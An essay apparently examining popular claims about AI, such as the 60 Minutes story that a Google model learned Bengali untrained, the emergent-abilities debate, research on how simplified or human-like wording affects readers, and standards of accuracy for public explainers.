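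## The claim that an AI taught itself something it was never trained on

In early 2023, according to the Daily Beast, US senator Chris Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT had "taught" itself advanced chemistry. That April, the American news programme *60 Minutes* said that a Google model had learned Bengali without being trained on it. In fact, the model's training data contained about 200 million tokens of Bengali.

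### Bengali on 60 Minutes

CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023) is the transcript of the broadcast. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, called "emergent properties" the most mysterious issue in AI. His example was a Google program that "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said that after very little prompting in Bengali, the program could "translate all of Bengali". Pelley didn't name the program, but CBS later told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, a language model Google had shown in 2022.

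Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, replied by pointing to Google's own paper on PaLM. According to BuzzFeed News, the paper gives Bengali's share of the training data as 0.026%. Even that small share of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens is about 203 million tokens, enough to fill about 2,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. The Daily Beast gives a slightly lower count of 194 million.

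Google's spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that nobody had trained it to translate or answer questions. His claim is much narrower than Pelley's. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had gone further at a company event in 2022, saying PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

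Pichai was wrong. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), which has two Google co-authors, reports 43,046 pairs of Bengali and English sentences with matching meanings in PaLM's training text. The pairs came from passages that mixed the two languages. Software did the matching, so some pairs are probably wrong, but it found thousands for each of the 44 languages in the study.

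Neither company seems to have corrected the broadcast. In May 2024, CBS's transcript still contained Pelley's sentence, and the editor's note below it said only that the text had been edited to match the video. Post's statement contradicted Pelley but defended Google's wording and didn't ask for a correction. The clip went viral again in February 2026. NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities"* (2026) explained that the model had already been trained on many languages, but attributed Manyika's description to Pichai.

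### What the prompt contributed

Manyika was right that a little prompting made a large difference. Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate English sentences into Bengali and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human ones.

| Prompt | Answers in Bengali | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language labels in English, no examples | 66.5% | 27.8 |
| Bengali's label written in Bengali, no examples | 99.5% | 43.5 |
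| Labels in English, five sample translations | 100% | 47.2 |

Changing one label couldn't have taught PaLM a language, and its parameters stayed the same throughout. The better prompts mainly clarified which language to answer in. Mitchell had given the same explanation, that a model trained on Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali".

Briakou and colleagues also tested whether the accidental translations in the training data mattered. They trained smaller models with and without the passages containing them, which were 0.5% of the examples. Without those passages, a model with 1 billion parameters fell from 12.5 to 5.1 on another 100-point scale for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English. A model with 8 billion parameters fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. This gives Google's defence some support, because it suggests that a larger model can learn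 much of what it needs for translation from text that isn't translated.

The team then removed nearly all the non-English text. The larger model still scored 17.3 on those four languages, partly because some foreign text probably slipped past the filters. Even researchers who try to keep a language out of the training data can't easily be sure they have succeeded.

### How scoring can create a jump

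"Emergent" has a technical meaning that Pelley's example didn't fit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. The definition doesn't require the ability to be missing from the training data. One of the paper's examples, answering questions in Persian, required both a large model and PaLM's multilingual training text.

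Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
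|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Increasing the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.70 hardly changes the final score, while increasing it from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the score from 0.35 to 0.90. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token has a 91% chance of getting every answer wrong and appearing to have no ability.

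Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models by having them add four-digit numbers. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

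Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. They found that the loss on the correct answers often improved in small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, and Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists also thought the scoring objection didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. The strict score is also the one that matters for many purposes, since an invoice total with one wrong digit is wrong. A useful ability can therefore appear quite suddenly even if the improvement behind it is gradual.

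### Jumps that better measures don't remove

Some jumps remain when researchers use scores that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models assigned to the right answer on two large sets of exam questions. That probability rose abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that luck is part of the explanation. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. When tested on 40-digit numbers, the networks at some sizes split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers used a measure that can change gradually, the loss on the worst token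 in each answer.

Suppose the chance of success at four model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and a network scores 90 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average score rises from 18 to 36, 54 and 72. But a company that trains only one model of each size might see scores of 0, 0, 90 and 90, and report that the ability appeared at the third size. Another company using the same method could see the jump at the second or fourth size.

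The amount of relevant training data can matter as much as model size. Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion parameters, reset part of it at random in 80 ways, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most copies never learned to answer in the right format. At 10%, only some learned it, and above 20%, all 80 did.

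Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with ten training runs for each size. In one test, the model was given the digits from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. In a typical run, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between two saved versions of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never showed it.

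The jump coincided with changes in attention. Among them, one part of the model learned to attend to the previous token and another to the earlier copy of the sequence. When the researchers inserted the later attention patterns into a version from before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that some jumps are real changes in the model. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the result doesn't show how many abilities of a leading system appear this way. Grokking also looked sudden, although the mechanism behind it had been growing for thousands of steps.

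### Can developers forecast abilities?

Scaling laws let developers forecast a model's loss, but its abilities are harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, it got worse as models improved, went up and down, was too noisy to read, followed no trend, or jumped. Small details of the test could also change the pattern. Scores on a common-sense quiz rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices and different models.

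*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training computation. Part of the disagreement is about when this holds. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple law in controlled experiments, but post-training can make models that used similar amounts of computation perform very differently. A forecast made before post-training may therefore miss much of what a finished chatbot can do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes extrapolating task performance as unsolved, even with carefully chosen measures.

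Poor experiments cause some of the difficulty. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the loss of larger models from models as small as 4 million parameters. They couldn't find a usable scaling law with only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. A developer can use this to predict that a new model will match an existing one, but it is much less help when the new model's loss is lower than any model has reached.

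### Four claims in one sentence

A listener who hears that an AI taught itself something it was never trained on may draw four conclusions. Nobody has counted how often each is true, so the last column gives a rough judgment.

| Conclusion | PaLM translating Bengali | AI abilities in general |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made it a goal | True, according to Google | True of most skills from pretraining, but often false of skills from post-training |
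| Nobody expected it | Doubtful, since GPT-3 could already translate in 2020 | Common for particular tasks, which are often hard to forecast |
| It was absent from the data | False | Rarely true of a whole skill, often true of a particular problem |
| It appeared suddenly | Unknown, and the programme gave no evidence | True of some skills, but many reported jumps depend on scoring |

A network can learn a skill from its training data and apply it to problems the data didn't include. The networks that added 40-digit numbers had never trained on a sum that long, but they had trained on many shorter ones.

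"Taught itself" is also misleading because it covers very different kinds of learning. *60 Minutes* applied the idea to both PaLM and AlphaZero, a chess program from Google's DeepMind. AlphaZero started with random moves and improved by playing tens of millions of games against itself, so "taught itself" is a fair description, but its makers did train it to win at chess. PaLM learned from text people had written and picked up a skill its makers say they hadn't aimed for.

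A viewer who believed Pelley might expect AI to work well in any language, however little text exists in it. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious properties makes it harder to write appropriate regulation. She also wanted companies to be held accountable for their technology, without being able to blame the AI.

Corrections of this claim can also mislead. The Daily Beast rightly pointed out that PaLM already knew Bengali, but then described such models as text predictors like the ones on a phone. A reader could conclude that AI never surprises its developers, which is false and could be dangerous. Developers can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of, and Wei and colleagues warn that risks may emerge in the same way as abilities.

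"Training gave an AI a skill its makers hadn't targeted" is as long as the original claim, and it doesn't imply that the skill arose without training. In a longer sentence, *60 Minutes* could have said, "This program learned to translate Bengali from text in its training data, although Google says it never set out to teach that skill."

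## What simplified explanations do to readers

The verdicts on the seven sentences depended partly on guesses about what listeners would conclude from them. Psychologists have tested such guesses for science writing in general, and a few teams have begun to test them for AI. Easy explanations tend to make people more confident, but there is much less evidence that any particular sentence about AI changes what people believe about AI or how they use it.

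### Easy texts and confident readers

For *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues gave laypeople articles about health research, some written for the general public and others for experts. Participants then had to advise a friend on the same health question. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that readers of the popular articles trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult someone more knowledgeable. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, they also agreed more with the articles' claims, though they admitted they weren't completely confident.

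The researchers call this the easiness effect. They think jargon reminds readers that a topic is complicated, while a smooth text makes it seem fairly easy. But popular and expert articles differ in tone and detail as well as difficulty, and advice to an imaginary friend is weak evidence about whether someone would skip a visit to the doctor.

A later experiment found the same effect with animated videos. Plain-language summaries were easier to understand than scientific abstracts, but viewers also found the research more credible and felt better able to evaluate it. First showing people a video designed to counter the bias made no difference.

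Extra confidence is a problem only if it grows more than knowledge does. Suppose a reader answers ten questions about AI, gets six right, and is on average 70% sure of each answer. An explainer then raises the score to seven and the average confidence to 95%. The reader has learned something, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 10 points to 25. *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (Nautilus, 2023) describes research that linked a little knowledge of science to this kind of overconfidence, though such a link doesn't show that one caused the other.

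People are especially likely to overrate how well they understand mechanisms. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each one worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and by more than in similar tests of factual knowledge or film plots. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth.

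Later studies have confirmed the illusion, but it is doubtful that exposing it moderates people's opinions. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a policy would work lowered their estimates of how well they understood it and became less extreme in their views of it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, participants again lowered their estimates, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

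"AI only predicts the next word" may encourage the illusion of understanding, because it sounds like a mechanism but leaves out how the model produces the prediction. "Nobody understands how AI works" could weaken that illusion. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found that people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after reading that experts fully understood it than after reading that experts did not. Telling readers that experts do not fully understand AI might therefore have the benefit of making them more modest about their own knowledge.

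### What people compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. The samples matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. After the researchers discarded unusable answers, including 276 that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, 11,790 remained. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. The largest were tools and brains, at 10% each, and several smaller groups resemble claims from earlier sections.

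| Comparison | Share of answers | Change over the period | Related claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 9% | Fell | AI looks up existing text |
| Library | 5% | Fell | AI stores what it has read |
| Child | 4% | Rose | AI learns from the people around it |
| Plant or other living thing | 2% | No clear trend | AI is grown |
| Ocean, jungle or other unexplored place | 2% | No clear trend | Nobody understands AI |

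These answers don't prove that people believe what their answers imply, because the researchers had told them not to worry about accuracy. Someone who compares AI to Google may mean only that both answer questions. The comparison is also more accurate for a chatbot that has a search tool.

The metaphors helped predict trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and survey date together explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the 20 types of metaphor raised this to about 15%, and adding scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor sounded raised it to 21%. All these factors together explained 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

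But the metaphor may result from the trust, since someone who already likes a chatbot is more likely to call it a friend. Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period and warmth rose by 41%, but the rise in warmth is hard to interpret because the automatic scores are crude. They placed the answer "Its a computer predicting the next word It has no understanding" among the warm descriptions of AI, and one about a "forever friend" among the cold ones.

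Smaller studies have looked more closely at what users think a chatbot is doing. Lin cites one by Brachman and colleagues (2025), whose participants confused generating an answer with searching for one. A person who thinks a chatbot has retrieved an answer will assume that a source for it exists. In another 2025 study, by Jones and colleagues, users misunderstood what an assistant's different kinds of memory store and reuse. Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups and found that laypeople's theories about chatbots shaped how they interacted with them. Such studies can show that a misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is or which explanation, if any, produced it.

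### Does human-like wording mislead people?

Critics often blame misunderstandings of AI on language that describes machines as if they were people, such as saying that a model "thinks". Lin cites evidence that such language has become more common in computer science papers and is even stronger in news stories about them. Researchers can measure it by replacing a system's name with a blank and having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" fits better than "it". After ChatGPT appeared, news coverage also described AI in more human terms and focused more on danger. However, measuring the wording doesn't establish whether readers believe it.

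Two experiments suggest that wording alone has little immediate effect on readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. Most participants read about either language models or recommendation systems, described in human-like or plainer language. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

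The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The wording had little or no effect on the answers. A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially, so the survey could detect a shift. Hou and colleagues tested only one reading session, and they note that repeated exposure could still matter. Their experiment also can't show how the claim "nobody understands AI" affects readers, because both versions of the text about language models included it.

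*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 954 people chose between pairs of invented products, such as two sources of legal advice. In each pair, one product was randomly assigned a human-like description and the other a plain one. Asked which product they would trust for themselves, participants chose the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They did prefer human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. The overall result is more convincing because Emily Bender, a prominent critic of human-like language about AI, co-wrote the study.

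Participants had to choose one of the two, however, and some said they had picked the one they disliked less. The experiment can show which description people prefer, but not whether they trust either product too much.

A chatbot's manner may influence people more than anything they read about it. Someone who learns from a newspaper that AI only predicts words may spend the rest of the week talking to a program that sounds like a sympathetic friend. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 115 people talked to chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. All three qualities predicted trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which users were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot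 even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

### A video about next-word prediction

One research team has tested an explanation very close to "AI only predicts the next word". Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, recruited 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video:

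- The machine video explained that language models "simply predict what word comes next", with a short account of attention and probability.
- The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing requests.
- The companion video called them "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend.

Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned.

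The machine video had no reliable effect on these ratings. This is some evidence against the worry that hearing about next-word prediction makes people dismiss what AI can do. But the researchers planned their sample to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed smaller ones. They didn't ask about specific abilities, such as whether a chatbot can choose a rhyme before writing the line. The video also left out post-training, so nobody knows whether a fuller explanation would have had a different effect.

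People who had watched any of the videos rated their confidence in their answers at 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for those who had watched none, although the two groups gave nearly the same average ratings of mental capacities. This resembles the easiness effect, except that the comparison group saw no explanation rather than a harder one. The questions about mental capacities also had no agreed right answers, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified. The machine and tool videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

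Seeing more of a mind in AI didn't make people trust it more. Viewers of the companion video rated their trust in a language model's output at 4.31, lower than the 4.77 given by viewers of the tool video. Anyone who warned against human-like descriptions on the grounds that they raise trust would have predicted the opposite.

### What people do with AI's answers

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people across four groups. The effect of the companion video on beliefs appeared again. Participants also answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, after reading an invented AI system's reply to each one. Half the replies were wrong and half contradicted themselves, and a reply could have both flaws, either one, or neither.

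The videos made almost no difference to how often people followed the AI, which ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups. But viewers of the machine video followed only 57% of replies that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. This wariness is useful, but it wouldn't necessarily have improved their scores, because half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer. Participants generally had no way of knowing which replies were correct, and they followed the wrong ones at least as often as the right ones.

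*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects on behaviour from a two-hour school workshop. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging and improving requests to a chatbot. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not attended it solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a request for each problem and left important details out of half of these requests.

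| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a request with details missing | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using such a request | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who attended the workshop also got modestly higher marks. The study assigned whole classes by timetable in one French school, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop combined explanation with practice, and the results can't separate their effects. Crediting the explanation alone would be unwise, since *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites several studies in which explaining an AI's decisions didn't stop people from relying on it too much.

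Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking didn't reliably predict how they used the chatbot. Asking people in a survey whether they know the limits of AI is therefore a poor substitute for watching them use it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only one of the seven sentences and measured what readers then knew, how sure they were and what they did. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run:

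1. Give five randomly chosen groups the same short news article. Four versions each contain one extra sentence: "Nobody understands how AI works", "Experts only partly understand how AI works", "AI only predicts the next word" or "Most chatbots write one word at a time". The fifth has none of them.
2. Ask factual questions that research has answered, such as whether a model's parameters change during a conversation, and have readers say how sure they are of each answer.
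3. Have readers solve problems with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, pay them for correct solutions, and record when they check its answers.
4. Ask how much they trust AI, how dangerous they think it is and what rules they would support.
5. Repeat the questions a month later.

One sentence will probably have a small effect, so the groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the study would need about 1,570 people in each, or 7,850 across all five groups. At the $15 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, a 20-minute session for everyone would cost about $39,000, not including the bonuses and the follow-up.

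The factual questions and the chatbot task would provide evidence of whether a sentence misleads people. A change in trust, fear or support for regulation wouldn't be enough to show this, because an accurate sentence can change those too.

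## What standard of accuracy public explainers should meet

Until someone runs such an experiment, explainers have to choose their words without knowing exactly what readers will take from them. They could hold a sentence to any of four standards:

- It is literally true.
- It is true within an approximation that the explainer states.
- It leads the audience to no false conclusion about anything they have to decide.
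- It is a useful first step in teaching, even if it is false.

### Literal truth

Literal truth is the easiest standard to apply, because anyone can check a sentence against the facts without asking how readers interpret it. "AI is grown, not designed" fails this standard, since nothing in a computer literally grows and people design much of an AI system, but it quickly conveys that developers don't choose the mechanisms inside a model. "Nobody fully understands how AI works" is literally true, but it can mislead readers more than the false sentence does by making the gaps in understanding sound small.

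Trott thinks people who explain science should be as precise as they can without losing the main point. That is good advice for someone who has a whole paragraph, but it is harder to follow when space is short. The plain sentence he prefers to the five-word metaphor "LLMs are grown, not made" is 42 words long.

### Falsehoods that help people understand

Science itself fails a strict test of literal truth. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2004) that many models and idealisations are "felicitous falsehoods", which depart from the facts but are true enough for their purpose. Her later paper, *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), describes how biologists treat a species as infinitely large. Chance has no effect in an infinite population, so the model shows how gene variants would spread if chance played no part.

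Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, describes idealisations as assumptions scientists make without regard for whether they are true, often knowing they are false. *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) argues that science depends on them because nature is very complicated and human minds are limited. One of her examples is a drop of water forming at a tap. Just before the drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity, which makes very difficult equations solvable. Elgin accepts the example but thinks Potochnik puts too much weight on human limitations. She argues that even someone who could solve the full equations for every liquid and every tap might miss what the simple model shows, that gravity is irrelevant at the breaking point and that different liquids share the same shape there.

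If Potochnik is right, explainers simplify to suit what the reader can follow, and they should give a better-prepared reader a fuller explanation. On Elgin's view, extra detail can leave even an expert worse off, because people assume that whatever a speaker mentions matters.

Both philosophers defend only some simplifications. Elgin expects a model to help people draw informative conclusions and to block misleading ones, and she notes that a model may do this for one purpose but not another. For example, diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a long ellipse, though the orbit's length and width differ by only about one part in 7,000. An astronomer knows that the drawing shows only that the orbit is an ellipse. A pupil who doesn't know this may conclude that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun.

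Potochnik adds that different parts of a model need different degrees of accuracy. The standard equations for predators and prey assume that predators never get full, which does no harm. But the equations are of little use unless they are roughly right about how fast prey multiply without predators. Similarly, nobody takes the ball literally when training is described as a ball rolling downhill, but "downhill" has to be roughly right.

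### Truth within a stated approximation

Physicists can often say where an idealisation stops working. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant. It ignores the attraction between molecules and the space they take up. The van der Waals equation adds a correction for each:

(p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 and b about 0.0427, in units based on litres, bars and moles. At 27 °C, the two equations give these pressures for one mole:

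| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Ideal gas law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 litres | 1 bar | 0.996 bar | 0.4% |
| 2.49 litres | 10 bar | 9.59 bar | 4% |
| 0.499 litres | 50 bar | 40 bar | 25% |

An engineer can therefore use the simple law at ordinary pressure and switch to a better one for a pressurised tank.

"Training is a ball rolling downhill" also has a known range of validity that a teacher can state in a sentence, at least for the simple bowl-shaped valley described earlier. There, the parameter moves to the bottom without overshooting if the curvature multiplied by the step size is less than 1.

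Nobody has worked out the range of systems for which "AI only predicts the next word" is a good approximation. The sentence is roughly fair for old phone autocomplete but wrong for a model that selects a rhyme before writing the line. For products in between, there is no measure of how wrong it is. The accuracy of most lay sentences about AI similarly depends on which system they describe and when. Writers can't state the size of the error, but they can name the system and give the date.

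### No false conclusion about a decision

A reader who thinks that Llama 3.1 405B has trillions of parameters, when it has 406 billion, will probably do nothing differently. So "An AI is trillions of numbers" meets this standard for most people, even though it is false of that model. But a buyer who compares products by size might make a worse choice because of the error.

The claim that a model is a copy of its training data is riskier because it could persuade a little-known novelist to join a lawsuit over a book that the model can't reproduce. AI companies' usual reply, that a model learns only patterns, could persuade the author of a bestseller not to sue even though the model can reproduce the whole book.

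Whether an explanation is misleading also depends on what its audience cares about. *Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre, 2025) borrows an example from medicine, in which a strict vegetarian needs to know that a pill contains gelatin, but another patient may not. The main weakness of this standard is that explainers have to know something about their audience to meet it.

### Lies to children

Terry Pratchett, Ian Stewart and Jack Cohen popularised the phrase "lies to children" in *The Science of Discworld*. They meant a false statement that "leads the child's mind towards a more accurate explanation". Kastens and Chayes (2011), in *Telling Lies to Children*, set out to identify the least harmful ones. Kim Kastens is a geoscientist, and Dana Chayes is her daughter, who was then 15. They suggest five criteria:

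1. Leaving something out is better than saying something false.
2. A later teacher shouldn't have to unteach the lesson.
3. Pupils shouldn't be able to spot a contradiction that the teacher can't explain.
4. The teacher should know the fuller truth and simplify on purpose.
5. The simplification should fit into a planned series of lessons.

Telling young children that the Moon causes the tides is fairly harmless, because it only leaves out the Sun. It is worse to tell them they can't subtract a larger number from a smaller one, because someone will have to contradict that later.

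"AI predicts the next word" is a good first lesson by these criteria because a later teacher can add to it. If the first teacher says that AI "only" predicts the next word, the later one has to correct the lesson. "An AI taught itself something it was never trained on" fails badly because it is false, it conflicts with the later lesson that skills come from training, and *60 Minutes* doesn't seem to have known that it was simplifying.

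Walsh and Currie (2015), in *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, accept that teaching requires white lies but still argue for "a tempered respect for the historical facts". Teachers have a much better case than journalists for defending a simplification as a useful first step, because a school can plan the next lesson, while a newspaper reader may never see another explanation of AI.

### Lin's six misconceptions

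Lin offers a more practical tool in his July 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. Its main table pairs each of six misconceptions about language models with the truth behind it and the distinction it blurs. In simplified form:

| Misconception | Grain of truth | What it blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete or stochastic parrots | Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token | The training goal and the finished system |
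| They are the average of the internet | They learn probabilities from a huge body of text | The probabilities and the particular words a product picks |
| They just memorise their training data | They repeat some of it word for word | Information in the parameters, in the current text and in outside storage |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The parameters are fixed, but products may keep notes | The same three kinds of memory |
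| Post-training is a removable filter | Post-training changes the parameters that hold knowledge and skills | Changes to the model and filters around it |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at a task and being an agent with beliefs and aims |

Calling a model the "average of the internet" confuses the model with one way of using it. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A product that always picks the most likely word will never use the other two, while one that picks at random according to these probabilities will use the third about one time in five. Lin therefore attributes bland writing mostly to companies' choices about their products.

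Post-training changes the parameters, which corrects the "removable filter" idea, but Lin presents this fact as the idea's grain of truth. His text contains a better one, which is that companies also put separate filters around a model and can sometimes remove them.

Lin then applies the table to the AI policies of SAGE, an academic publisher, and two American psychology associations, as they stood on 1 April 2026. Besides the warnings about plausible nonsense and copied text discussed earlier, he criticises three statements:

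| Policy | Lin's objection | What he would ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE: models trained only up to a certain year may have incomplete knowledge | A system with a search tool can find newer information | Does this system look things up, and how did the author check the claims? |
| American Psychological Association: the organisation running an AI "will likely have access to" what authors enter | Products store and reuse data in different ways | Where is the data, who can see it, and how long do they keep it? |
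| SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science: AI models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" | This treats thinking as all or nothing | Which tasks are at issue, and how reliably does this system do them? |

Lin's questions would help someone drafting a policy more than a psychologist about to paste a patient's notes into a chatbot. The American Psychological Association's warning would lead that psychologist to stop, which is usually the right decision, and the word "likely" allows for exceptions. Lin also has no data from authors or editors to support his view of what such wording encourages people to believe. A study he cites found that about 70% of journals had AI policies, but it detected no difference in AI-assisted writing between those journals and the rest, so better wording might not change much.

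Some of Lin's own wording is open to the objection he makes to the publishers. He criticises them for building a strong claim about thinking into their rules, but he states flatly that language models have no "phenomenal consciousness", meaning no experiences, and cites an earlier paper of his own for this. He is more careful in his conclusion, where he says that his framework doesn't settle whether models understand, reason, have agency or deserve moral standing. The cautious version is easier to defend, because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness.

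### What editors and lawmakers ask for

News organisations have paid particular attention to language that makes AI sound human. In 2023 the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, told journalists not to give AI human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and to remember that the people who build it have their own biases and aims (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). The language writer Mignon Fogarty, quoted in PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*, adds that writers shouldn't give AI a human name or describe it as excited to help. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the May 2026 edition has a longer chapter on AI, in which AP advises anyone who uses the term "AI agent" to explain what the technology is being used for.

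The advice about agents is more useful than the rule about human-like language, because it makes the writer describe a particular system. A writer who followed the rule would avoid "an AI taught itself", but could still write "nobody understands how AI works" or "AI only predicts the next word". The rule may also address a smaller problem than many people assume. In a study reported by News From The States, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University were surprised to find that writers didn't typically describe AI in human terms. Even writers who used "learns" weren't always treating the technology as a person. In the experiments described in the previous section, human-like wording also had little immediate effect on readers.

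Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published a broader checklist in 2022 after analysing more than 50 news articles about AI. Their 18 pitfalls include repeating company publicity, leaving out limitations and reporting performance figures without caveats. They also warn against describing AI as a black box, because that draws attention away from design choices that developers should answer for. Most of the pitfalls involve making AI sound more impressive than it is, so a journalist could avoid all 18 and still write that AI only predicts the next word.

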